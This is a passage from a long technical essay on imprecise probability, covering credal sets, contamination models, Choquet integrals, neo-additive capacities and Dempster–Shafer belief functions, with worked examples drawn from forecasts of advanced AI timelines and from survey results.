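The statistician Peter Walley, who set out the theory systematically in 1991, read the lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which the forecaster would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the forecaster would sell. Buying at 40 cents brings an expected profit of at least 5 cents under every member of the set. At 50 cents, the expected result of buying ranges from a loss of 5 cents to a gain of 10, and that of selling ranges from a gain of 5 cents to a loss of 10, so the forecaster may reasonably do neither.

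Conjugacy follows from the prices too. Selling the ticket on A for 60 cents leaves the seller 60 cents richer if A doesn't happen and 40 cents poorer if it does. Buying a ticket on not-A for 40 cents has the same results. The lowest selling price for A must therefore be $1 minus the highest buying price for not-A.

Bruno de Finetti, who founded the older betting account of probability, required a person to buy and sell at the same price, which produces a single additive probability. Walley dropped this requirement, and the resulting gap between the prices does not expose the forecaster to a certain loss. If the forecaster bought tickets on A, B, C and D separately, they would pay at most 85 cents in total for a sure dollar, and if they sold all four, they would demand at least $1.45. The forecaster would also pay up to a dollar for all four as a package, because the package is worth a dollar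 under every probability in the set.

Real dealers also quote two prices, partly to make a profit. Bradley cites evidence that the gap can also grow with uncertainty about what the dealer is selling. But a gap is poor evidence that a dealer's beliefs are imprecise, because a dealer with a definite probability would also widen it to guard against traders who know more. *Imprecise Probability I*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the gap for a company's shares widens before the company announces earnings, because such traders may be about to arrive.

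The comment also mentions doubt about whether anyone will settle a bet. This could easily affect scenario B, since outsiders may never learn what a developer is keeping for internal use. Suppose a trader gives 0.5 to a finding that B is true, 0.4 to a finding that it is false and 0.1 to no finding, which would make tickets on both sides worthless. The trader would pay 50 cents for a ticket on B and 40 cents for one on not-B. By conjugacy, those prices look like the interval [0.50, 0.60], although all three of the trader's probabilities are precise.

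### A base forecast mixed with an arbitrary one

Statisticians had a use for this kind of set well before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1960s Peter Huber wanted methods that would still work if a small share of the measurements came from some unknown source, such as a faulty instrument. He mixed a base distribution with an arbitrary one, and the result is now called the contamination model. In the AI example, the base is the rescaled forecast of 0.529, 0.353, 0.118 and 0. Each member of the credal set has the form

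P = 0.85 × base + 0.15 × Q,

where Q can be any distribution over A, B, C and D.

This gives the same set as before. If a distribution P gives at least 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 to A, B and C, subtracting those amounts leaves non-negative remainders that sum to 0.15. Dividing the remainders by 0.15 gives the required distribution Q. Conversely, 0.85 times the base distribution gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and adding 0.15 times Q cannot lower these values. For any event that is neither impossible nor certain, the lower probability is 0.85 times its base probability, and the upper probability is 0.15 higher than the lower probability.

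Here the 0.15 is the weight the forecaster puts on the possibility that the reasoning behind the list is wrong. This differs from giving D a probability of 0.15, because even if the reasoning is wrong, A may still happen for a reason the forecaster never considered, so the weight can go to outcomes other than D.

A recent failed forecast shows the effect of the extra weight. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues' group, the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Even its model's most aggressive forecast gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred from a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that AI was speeding up progress at the developer Anthropic by about that factor.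 A reader who had mixed the August forecast with an arbitrary one, with weights of 0.85 and 0.15, would have had a lower probability of about 0.03 and an upper probability of 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.15, or about 0.18. That reader would not have predicted the speedup either, but would have had no grounds for betting heavily against it.

The contamination model is simple, but it gives every event an interval of the same width, 0.15, even if the forecaster has firm views about C and almost none about B. The 0.15 is also a precise number, and it limits how high the probability of D can be. Someone who thinks D might have a probability of 0.30 needs a larger weight or a different set.

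### Four kinds of range that look similar

Forecasters of AI publish many ranges, and most of them are not imprecise probabilities.

A wide distribution over dates is often confused with an imprecise probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2050. The forecaster is very unsure about the date but gives each deadline a single probability, which anyone can score. The range from 2027 to 2050 is a range of years, not of probabilities. METR's estimate of the current speed of AI progress at Anthropic also gives a range for a quantity. Lifland and colleagues report that METR put the speed at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

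A confidence interval describes an unknown probability through the performance of a method over many samples. Suppose someone studies 20 earlier technologies and finds that developers released 9 of them widely within five years. The observed rate is 0.45, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66. The 95% means that if researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. An 80% confidence interval from the same 20 cases would be narrower. A credal interval has no confidence level. A forecaster could adopt [0.26, 0.66] as a credal interval for A, but that takes a further judgement that the 20 technologies are a fair guide to AI.

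A probability over probabilities is harder to tell apart from a credal set, since both involve many distributions. Suppose the forecaster thinks the right probability for A is either 0.45 or 0.60 and gives each an even chance. Then the probability of A is simply

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.525,

and the forecaster should buy the ticket on A at any lower price and sell it at any higher one. The weights have turned the range back into a single number. A credal set has no weights over its members, and so it has no average.

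When nothing favours one value over another, adding equal weights makes the forecast depend on which quantity gets them. Bradley explains this using a problem that Joseph Bertrand raised in the nineteenth century. If two quantities are inversely related, a distribution that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other. For example, all that anyone knows about some technical obstacle might be that researchers will need between one and four years to overcome it. A uniform distribution over the time gives a 1/3 chance that they finish within two years. A uniform distribution over their speed, from a quarter of the obstacle per year to the whole of it, gives a 2/3 chance. The same ignorance leads to both answers, and a credal set can include both.

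Finally, a spread of opinion among people can be mistaken for an imprecise probability. Ten experts whose probabilities for A run from 0.45 to 0.60 may each hold a precise belief. Their range measures disagreement, and it would shrink to a point if they all copied one another and said 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce compares a credal set to a committee whose members have different probabilities, as does Bradley, but in this comparison the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. A reader can turn a real panel into a credal set by treating every panelist's view as acceptable without weighting the views, but no panelist has to hold the resulting imprecise belief.

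### What the 35–65% range represents

Lifland and colleagues give a probability of 35–65% that AI will beat top experts before 2028. This range could express one shared imprecise belief, or it could span several people's separate estimates.

The range probably reflects differing opinions, since the post has six authors and the sentence before the range is about what "all of us forecast". The six also attribute different forecasts to different people. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom they call the most bullish of the group, had earlier given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland, in a message that Zvi quotes, says his median for the same event moved from about 2030 to 2027. A median is the date by which a person gives the event an even chance, so stating one implies a precise probability for that date.

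The betting account provides a way to check what the range represents. Suppose each author can buy or sell, at 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. If the range is a spread of opinion, the author at 35% will want to sell and the author at 65% will want to buy. If all six share a credal interval of [0.35, 0.65], none of them will do either.

The difference affects how the forecast can be used. Under the first reading, readers can average the six numbers and score each author when 2028 arrives. Doing either with a shared credal interval requires a further rule. The range also leaves out the views of people who did not write the post. Zvi puts the probability that AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while all six authors consider it likely.

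The post's comparison of methods could be used to build a credal set. One calculation that Lifland and colleagues describe gives February 2027 as the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers. A simple extrapolation from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. If one treats both dates as medians, the first method puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 above one half and the second puts it below. A forecaster who saw no good way to weight the methods could keep both distributions, as Bradley describes researchers doing when they rerun a model with different settings to see which results still hold. Lifland and colleagues instead made overall judgements that took all the methods into account.

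### Learning from evidence

To update a credal set, the forecaster applies Bayes' theorem to each member and collects the results. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The forecaster multiplies the prior odds on A by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if A is false.

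Suppose a developer rents far more computing capacity than it needs for internal work, which is twice as likely under A as under B, C or D. The lowest member starts with odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Doubling gives 1.64, a probability of 0.62. The highest starts with odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and ends with odds of 3, a probability of 0.75. The interval has moved from [0.45, 0.60] to [0.62, 0.75] and narrowed slightly. After five independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, it would be [0.963, 0.980], and the starting imprecision would hardly matter.

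Now suppose the forecaster knows only that the likelihood ratio lies between 1 and 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the lowest member at 0.45, and a ratio of 4 raises the highest member's odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 0.86. The new interval, [0.45, 0.86], is nearly three times as wide as the old one, even though the evidence cannot count against A. Five such pieces of evidence, each with a ratio anywhere from 1 to 4, would give [0.45, 0.999], so gathering more evidence doesn't narrow the interval when its meaning is this uncertain. This second case is probably more common in AI forecasting than the first, and a scenario that nobody has described has no stated likelihood.

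Bayes' theorem cannot update any member that assigns the evidence a probability of zero, so the forecaster drops such members. If a government halt rules out A, B and C, the forecaster drops every member that assigned D a probability of zero, and all the remaining members now assign D a probability of 1. The forecaster can therefore update the credal set on evidence for which the rescaled precise forecast has no update.

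Weaker evidence for D raises only its upper probability. If something happens that is ten times as likely under D as under each of the other scenarios, the upper probability of D rises from 0.15 to 0.64, but the lower probability stays at zero because the members of the set that gave D zero probability still do. A forecaster who wants both ends of the interval to respond should give D a small positive minimum. With a minimum of 0.02, the same evidence would raise the lower probability to 0.17.

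Evidence does not narrow a starting interval of [0, 1], the set of probabilities that might seem to represent complete ignorance about A. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely under A as under not-A, a starting probability of one in a million rises to about one in a thousand, and one in a billion rises to about one in a million. Any result between 0 and 1 can be reached from a starting probability with odds 1,000 times smaller, so every value in the interval reappears after the update. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Bradley traces the problem to Levi's work of 1980.

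Repeated trials don't always help. Bradley imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses. If the set contains every possible starting opinion about the coin, some of them will barely change after the ten tosses. One might carry the same weight as 10,000 earlier tosses with a single head. The probability of heads on the next toss would then be (1 + 8)/(10,000 + 10), less than one in a thousand.

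Walley later proposed solving this problem by limiting how much each starting opinion in the set can count against new evidence. Each one counts as only two earlier tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. The probability of heads on the first toss can still be almost anything from 0 to 1, but after 8 heads in 10 tosses it lies between (0 + 8)/12 and (2 + 8)/12, or 0.67 and 0.83. The limit is a substantive assumption, and it helps only when there are repeated tosses to learn from. For a transition that happens once, a forecaster who starts at [0, 1] will stay there until the result is known.

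### Dilation

Updating can also make a precise probability imprecise, and it can do so whatever the evidence turns out to be. In a standard example that Bradley gives, someone tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin whose chance of heads, x, could be anything from 0 to 1. The person then announces only whether the coins landed the same way up.

The chance that both landed heads is x/2 and the chance that both landed tails is (1 − x)/2, so the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever x may be. If the announcement is "the same", the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes

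(x/2) / (1/2) = x,

and x could be anything. If the announcement is "different", it becomes 1 − x, which could also be anything. The listener was certain that the fair coin had a probability of 1/2, and either announcement replaces that with [0, 1]. This is dilation: an observation widens the interval for an event no matter which result comes in.

People who forecast AI are in the same situation when they hear from a source of unknown reliability. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to a developer releasing its newest model this year, and a spokesperson then announces whether it will. The chance that the announcement is true is between 0.3 and 0.9, whether the answer is yes or no. The forecaster's probability of a release becomes the interval [0.3, 0.9] after a yes and [0.1, 0.7] after a no, so either answer replaces a single number with a wide interval.

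The philosopher Roger White considers this kind of result a serious objection to credal sets. It is odd because the listener would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on heads before the announcement about the coins, but nothing afterwards, whichever announcement comes. The listener therefore has a reason to avoid hearing the announcement.

Joyce and several others reply that dilation is the right response. Bradley argues that the announcement's relevance to the fair coin is unknown, even though it seems irrelevant. If the mystery coin were biased towards heads, "the same" would be good evidence that the fair coin had landed heads, and if it were biased towards tails, good evidence that the fair coin had landed tails. Keeping the probability that the fair coin landed heads at 1/2 after the announcement means setting x to exactly 1/2, and so claiming to know that the mystery coin is fair. This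 reply seems correct about the evidence, and it applies equally well to the spokesperson. But anyone can still predict that the forecast will get vaguer, which is awkward in practice.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Surveys of AI researchers show a pattern that might be a sign of imprecise belief. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years.

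The two versions should have agreed, apart from noise, but the one with fixed probabilities produced earlier forecasts. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 40. Respondents asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for most of the narrower tasks and occupations they asked about, and in earlier trials with members of the public.

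The usual remedy was to fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves from both versions. In 2016 this gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers used both versions again, and the combined estimate was 2047. Those dates are now mainly of historical interest, since many forecasts have moved much earlier, but the gap between the versions still needs an explanation.

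*Imprecise Probability I* suggests, only as a possible explanation, that each version of the question elicits a different end of an imprecise belief. Someone asked to name the year in which the chance reaches 50% gives the earliest year in which at least one member of the credal set reaches it, and so reports an upper probability. Someone asked to state the chance for a given year gives the smallest value in the set, which is a lower probability. On this account, the typical researcher in 2016 had an interval of about [0.30, 0.50] for the 40-year mark, and neither group made a mistake.

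The rival explanation is that the question's wording influences people's answers. Mentioning a 50% chance may make the event seem plausible, and asking for a probability may lead people to start from a low number when the event is unfamiliar.

Two things favour the rival explanation. First, the suggestion relies on an asymmetry that the questions don't require. A cautious person could just as well name the year by which every member of the set reaches 50%, which would make the answers with fixed probabilities no earlier than the others. Second, according to the description of the effect quoted in the comment, people who give a year only for a 10% chance answer differently from people who also have to give years for 50% and 90%. The year in which an upper probability reaches 10% shouldn't depend on which other questions are asked.

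The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues provides a further reason. The combined estimate for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the estimate for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be about the same as the first or earlier. Both questions were asked in both versions, so a switch between upper and lower probabilities cannot account for the 69-year gap. Wording clearly has large effects on these respondents' answers for other reasons.

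Conjugacy suggests a direct test, in which one group gives the chance that such machines will exist within 40 years and another gives the chance that they will not. If people answer with lower probabilities, the typical answers should be 0.30 for the first group and 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the second, which sum to 0.80. Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts a sum of 1, because it defines the probabilities of an event and its opposite as their shares of the total support for both.

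A question about dice would also help, because nobody needs to have imprecise beliefs about a fair die. The chance of at least one six reaches about one half after four throws. If people asked for the number of throws still give systematically lower answers than those implied by people asked for probabilities, the cause must be the wording.

A weaker version of the suggestion is easier to believe. Someone with no definite probability has a range of acceptable answers, and small changes in wording can move their reply within that range. Vague beliefs would then be a condition for a large framing effect, but the two replies would not have to be the ends of an interval. So it would be a mistake to treat [0.30, 0.50] from the 2016 survey as the researchers' lower and upper probabilities. To measure those, a survey would have to ask each person for both, for instance as the highest price at which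 they would buy a bet and the lowest at which they would sell it.

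## Capacities and expected values without additivity

The lower probabilities in the AI example are not additive, but they follow three rules: the impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than any event it contains. Any function that follows these rules is a capacity. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) also requires a kind of continuity, but a forecaster with a finite list of outcomes can ignore it. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in 1953, and economists began using them to represent beliefs in the 1980s.

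Four outcomes make 16 events, and these rules fix the values of only the impossible event and the certain event. A capacity can therefore need 14 separate numbers, while a precise forecast needs only three because additivity determines the rest.

A capacity v is superadditive if v(E or F) is at least v(E) + v(F) whenever E and F cannot both happen. Lower probabilities are superadditive, which is why the lower probabilities of A and not-A can sum to less than 1. A capacity is subadditive if v(E or F) is at most v(E) + v(F) for all such E and F, as is the case for upper probabilities.

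Convexity is a stronger condition than superadditivity, because it also covers events that overlap. A capacity is convex if, for all events E and F,

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

A capacity v is convex if v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F) for all events E and F. For example, let E be "A, B or C", with a lower probability of 0.85, and let F be "B, C or D", with a lower probability of 0.40. The right side is 1.25. On the left, "E or F" is certain and "E and F" is "B or C", which has a lower probability of 0.40, so the sum is 1.40 and the inequality holds for this pair. Every convex capacity is superadditive, since v(E and F) is zero when the events exclude each other, but some superadditive capacities are not convex.

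### Three meanings of "sub-additive"

| Where people use the word | What they mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The whole gets no more than the sum of its parts | Upper probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.90 for "A or B" |
| Part of the literature on uncertainty | Separate outcomes sum to less than 1 | Lower probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.85 |
| Psychology | People's estimates for the parts sum to more than their estimate for the whole | 73% in total for three natural causes of death, 58% for "natural causes" |

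Economists sometimes call lower probabilities sub-additive, although mathematicians call them superadditive, which means nearly the opposite. *Subadditive Probabilities and Portfolio Inertia* (Simonsen and Werlang, 1990) links these probabilities to investors who neither buy nor sell over a range of prices. Such a range appears when the lower probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 1.

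The psychologists' inequality has the same direction as the mathematicians', but it applies to descriptions of events. In Tversky and Koehler's support theory, the probabilities of an event and its opposite still sum to exactly 1, whereas the upper probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1.15. Calling a forecaster's probabilities sub-additive can therefore mean either that the forecaster has left some probability uncommitted or that detailed descriptions have inflated the probabilities. Writing out the inequality avoids this confusion.

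### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for non-additive probabilities is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. People first choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

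Most people choose red over black, and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Ellsberg did not run the experiment himself, but Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* reports that later studies found similar patterns. The two choices seem reasonable together because their chances of winning are known, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow", while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of "red or yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1.

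No additive probability can explain both choices. If people choose red because they think it more likely than black, then P(red) > P(black). If they choose "black or yellow" because they think it more likely than "red or yellow", then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

A capacity can explain them. Barnett and Ding (2024) give the one below in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, assuming for simplicity that each extra dollar is worth the same.

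| Bet | Capacity | Value of winning $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 1/6 | $16.67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | $50.00 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Yellow also gets 1/6, so the separate values for black and yellow add up to 1/3, while "black or yellow" gets 2/3. These numbers would suit someone who feels sure that the urn contains at least 15 black balls and at least 15 yellow ones. Siniscalchi uses a more cautious capacity that gives black and yellow zero each, which suits someone who cannot rule out that either colour is missing.

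*Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) turned this idea into a general theory of choice. Under the standard theory's independence axiom, someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black should also prefer a coin toss between the red bet and some third bet to a coin toss between the black bet and the same third bet. People who choose as Ellsberg expected break this axiom when the third bet is on yellow. Under Barnett and Ding's capacity, a toss between red and yellow is worth half of $50, or $25, and a toss between black and yellow is worth half of $66.67, or $33.33. The order reverses because yellow is a hedge for black, so the toss between them gives an even chance of winning whichever of the two colours comes up.

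Schmeidler kept independence only for options that cannot hedge one another. He called these options comonotonic, meaning that no change of outcome improves one and worsens the other. He proved that a person who satisfies this weaker axiom and some standard ones chooses as if they had a single capacity and a utility function for the prizes, and combined the two with the Choquet integral. In his model, people like hedging exactly when their capacity is convex.

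People with non-additive beliefs may reverse their choices when they learn more. Suppose they have chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black, and under the usual updating rule for capacities they now prefer red. So whatever they hear, "red or yellow" will look at least as good to them as the bet they chose. Defenders of additive probability take this as a sign that the original choices were mistaken. The objection is serious because Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, cite earlier proofs that people in Schmeidler's model who ignore what can no longer happen are sure to avoid such reversals only if their beliefs are additive.

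### The Choquet integral

With an additive probability, anyone can find an expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. This does not work for a capacity. Suppose a project pays 100 whatever happens. Its payoff is certain, so its value should be 100. Now raise the payoff to 101 in scenario A and leave it at 100 otherwise. Using the lower probabilities of A and not-A, the usual method gives

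101 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.40 = 85.45.

The project has improved, but its calculated value has fallen by almost 15. Gilboa (1987) warns in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities* that straightforward definitions of expected value tend to have faults like this one.

The Choquet integral avoids the fault by adding up improvements over the worst payoff. Sort the payoffs from highest to lowest, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ. The value is

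xₙ + (x₁ − x₂)v(1) + (x₂ − x₃)v(2) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)v(n − 1),

where v(k) is the capacity of the event that the payoff is one of the k highest. The project that pays 101 in A is now worth 100 + 1 × 0.45, or 100.45. When the capacity is additive, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

Suppose a company is considering a project that pays 100 in scenario A, 40 in B and nothing in C or D. Calculating the project's expected value from lower probabilities takes three steps.

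1. The project never pays less than 0, so the sum starts at 0.
2. It pays at least 40 if A or B happens. That event has a lower probability of 0.75, which adds 40 × 0.75 = 30.
3. It pays a further 60 if A happens. A has a lower probability of 0.45, which adds 60 × 0.45 = 27.

The lower value is 57. The same calculation with upper probabilities gives 40 × 0.90 + 60 × 0.60 = 72. These are also the smallest and largest expected values across the members of the credal set.

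In the lower value, the uncommitted 0.15 always counts towards the worst outcome, so C has a weight of 0.10 when something else is worse and 0.25 when C is the worst. According to Gilboa, the point of Ellsberg's example is that the weight people give an event depends on which other events are better or worse. A forecaster who assigned the 0.15 to D would use 0.10 for C in every case. If C cost the company 200 and D cost it nothing, the project would be worth 37 under that precise forecast, while its lower value would be 7.

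### What the unlisted outcome is worth

So far D has paid nothing. Suppose it could instead cost the company 200, perhaps because a war destroys what it has built. The worst payoff is now −200, and the project avoids it in A, B and C, which together have a lower probability of 0.85. The lower value becomes

−200 + 200 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.45 = 27.

The upper value stays at 72, because the credal set includes distributions that give D no probability.

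The lower value fell from 57 to 27 although no probability changed. If D still paid nothing, the forecaster would have had to raise the uncommitted weight from 0.15 to about 0.60 to get the same fall. So a forecaster can spend a long time deciding how much weight to leave uncommitted and still mislead the company if neither of them asks what an unlisted outcome would cost.

D can also bring a gain. If the gain is 500, the lower value is again 57 and the upper value is 132. Since D covers many futures, it may include both a loss of 200 and a gain of 500. The company should then use the loss for the lower value and the gain for the upper value, which gives a range from 27 to 132.

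The payoff in D also determines how much insurance is worth. A policy that pays 200 if D happens has a lower value of zero on its own, because D has a lower probability of zero. But for a company that would lose 200 in D, the policy raises the project's lower value from 27 to 57, so a company that judges by lower values should pay up to 30 for it. The yellow bet in Ellsberg's urn has the same effect. Two projects that rank the four scenarios in the same order cannot hedge each other, and their lower values add up.

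These calculations need a payoff for the worst outcome that D might contain. A company that has never imagined losing 200 will enter 0 instead and get 57. The Choquet integral can account for a loss without giving it a definite probability, but only if somebody has thought of that loss.

### When a capacity and a credal set agree

Any capacity has a core, which is the set of all probability distributions that assign every event at least the value that the capacity assigns it. In the AI example, the core of the lower probabilities is the credal set the forecaster started with. Schmeidler proved that the Choquet integral for a convex capacity equals the smallest expected value among the distributions in the core. A cautious company then gets the same answer whether the forecaster reports the set or the capacity.

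The two can differ when the credal set is smaller than the core. Take the smaller set of the forecaster who is unsure only about D, in which A is always 1.5 times as probable as B. A bet that wins 200 in A and loses 300 in B has an expected value of exactly zero under every distribution in this set. The lower probabilities of the set form a convex capacity, but they do not record the fixed ratio. The Choquet integral therefore combines the lowest probability of A with the highest probability of B and gives

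200 × 0.45 − 300 × 0.353 = −16.

No member of the set assigns both probabilities. The forecaster knows the bet is fair, but a reader who sees only the capacity will turn it down.

The Choquet integral and the worst expected value can also differ when the capacity is not convex. Suppose the forecaster has two models and no way to choose between them. One gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the other gives C and D 0.5 each. A project that pays 100 in A, 50 in C or D and nothing in B has an expected value of 50 under both. But A has a lower probability of 0, because the second model gives it a probability of 0, and "A, C or D" has a lower probability of 0.5. The Choquet integral is therefore 50 × 0 + 50 × 0.5, or 25, and every distribution in the core gives a higher value. Chau and colleagues prove that, with lower probabilities, the integral never exceeds the worst expected value in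 the credal set.

Some capacities have no corresponding set of beliefs. Someone who enjoys long shots might value a $1 ticket on A at 60 cents and one on not-A at 55 cents. No probability distribution gives at least 0.60 to A and at least 0.55 to not-A, because the two probabilities must sum to 1, so the core is empty. The capacity still accurately describes the person's willingness to bet.

In Schmeidler's model, a capacity of 0.45 for A reflects both what the person believes about A and how much they dislike betting on unclear odds. This is awkward for forecasting, because a reader usually wants only the belief. A credal set separates the two. The forecaster reports the set, and the reader decides how to act on it, for example by judging a project by its worst expected value. Siniscalchi also describes a rule from the economist Truman Bewley, under which one option beats another only if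 it has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. If a company is offered a certain 60 instead of the project worth between 57 and 72, it takes the 60 when it judges by the worst case, while Bewley's rule leaves the two unranked.

### Neo-additive capacities

Few forecasters could judge 14 separate numbers for four scenarios. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, propose a kind of capacity that needs only an ordinary forecast and two more parameters. They call it neo-additive, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive". One parameter, written δ here, measures distrust of the ordinary forecast. The other, ω, measures optimism, as the share of δ that goes to the best outcome. The rest of δ goes to the worst. A project's value is then

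(1 − δ) × expected payoff + δω × best payoff + δ(1 − ω) × worst payoff.

With the rescaled forecast of 0.529, 0.353, 0.118 and 0 as the base, the company's project has an expected payoff of 67.06. If δ is 0.15, a complete pessimist (ω = 0) values the project at 0.85 × 67.06, or 57, a complete optimist at 72, and someone halfway between at 64.5. If D could cost 200, the three values are 27, 72 and 49.5. D can lower the value despite its base probability of zero because a neo-additive capacity can still give weight to the best and worst outcomes.

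When ω is 0, the capacity consists of the lower probabilities of the contamination model, which mixes a base forecast with an arbitrary one. *Worst-case expected utility* (2015) offers another way to understand this case. It presents a special case of the neo-additive model in which people assume a worst-case scenario to cope with unforeseen contingencies. In the AI example, the company could add a scenario with a probability of 0.15, in which every project does as badly as it can, and then calculate expected values in the ordinary way.

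When ω is between 0 and 1, the capacity is in general neither convex nor subadditive. Suppose a forecaster values a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens at 50 cents for A, 35 cents for B, 80 cents for "A or B" and 45 cents for not-A. The tickets on A and B are together worth 5 cents more than the ticket on "A or B", but the tickets on A and not-A are together worth 5 cents less than a sure dollar.

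These four prices are enough to recover both parameters. Each ticket's price includes the weight on the best outcome, δω, once. The separate tickets on A and B together include it twice and the joint ticket includes it once, so the 5-cent difference between their combined price and the joint ticket's price means that δω is 0.05. The 5-cent shortfall on A and not-A equals the weight on the worst outcome minus the weight on the best, so the weight on the worst is 0.10. Distrust is the sum of the two weights, 0.15, and optimism is one third. Subtracting 0.05 from the price of A and dividing by 0.85 gives the base probability of 0.529. We can test the whole model by checking that the prices of every event and its opposite add up to 5 cents less than a dollar, as they should.

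Chateauneuf and colleagues designed the model to describe people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which is hard to explain if they weigh every outcome by its probability. Someone who gives extra weight to both the best and worst outcomes may well buy both. This extra weight doesn't shrink as the extreme outcome becomes less likely. If δω is 0.05 and every dollar is worth the same, a chance of winning a million dollars is worth at least $50,000, even if the odds are one in a trillion.

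That is a serious weakness for forecasts of advanced AI, where somebody can always describe a worse catastrophe. If the worst outcome under D is a loss of 10,000 instead of 200, the pessimist's value of the project falls from 27 to −1,443, however improbable that outcome is within D. The credal set in the AI example has the same weakness, because it allows D the full probability of 0.15 however D comes about. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving the most extreme outcomes their own entries and small upper probabilities, but this takes more than two parameters.

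The model responds to surprises in a sensible way. Under the updating rule that Eichberger and colleagues study, learning that an event with base probability π has happened changes the distrust from δ to

δ / (δ + (1 − δ)π).

If AI better than top experts exists by the end of 2030, the forecaster learns that A or B is true. The base forecast gave this event a probability of 0.882, so distrust rises only from 0.15 to 0.17. If no such AI exists by then, the forecaster learns that C or D is true. This event had a base probability of 0.118, so distrust rises to 0.60. Separating a new scenario from a residual event has the opposite effect.

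To use the model for four scenarios, a forecaster would report three base probabilities and a value for δ. Nobody is better placed to state δ, because distrust describes the forecaster's own reasoning. The forecaster should leave ω, the optimism parameter, to the forecast's users, who know their own payoffs. A ministry planning for a disaster and an investor looking for a rare success can reasonably use different values of ω with the same forecast.

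## Belief functions and evidence that favours no single outcome

Some evidence supports a group of outcomes without favouring any one of them. Suppose a forecaster learns that a developer expects to build AI better than top experts by 2030 but hasn't decided whether to release it. This supports the pair of outcomes "built and released" and "built but not released", but gives no reason to favour either. A forecaster who gives precise probabilities still has to divide the support between them. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out an alternative in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. In their theory, the forecaster can put weight on the pair and leave it there until further evidence favours one of the two outcomes.

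The weights are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. If m(X) is the weight on a set of outcomes X, any event E has two values:

- The belief in E is the sum of m(X) over every set X that lies wholly inside E.
- The plausibility of E is the sum of m(X) over every set X that shares at least one outcome with E.

In the AI example, the forecaster puts 0.45 on {A}, 0.30 on {B}, 0.10 on {C} and 0.15 on the whole list {A, B, C, D}. The only weighted set inside A is {A}, so the belief in A is 0.45. The whole list also includes A, so the plausibility of A is 0.45 + 0.15, or 0.60. These are the ends of the interval [0.45, 0.60] that the credal set gave for A, and the same method reproduces the intervals for all the other events.

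Now suppose the news about the developer justifies moving 0.10 from the whole list to {A, B}. The intervals for A and B don't change, but the interval for "A or B" narrows from [0.75, 0.90] to [0.85, 0.90], and the one for D from [0, 0.15] to [0, 0.05].

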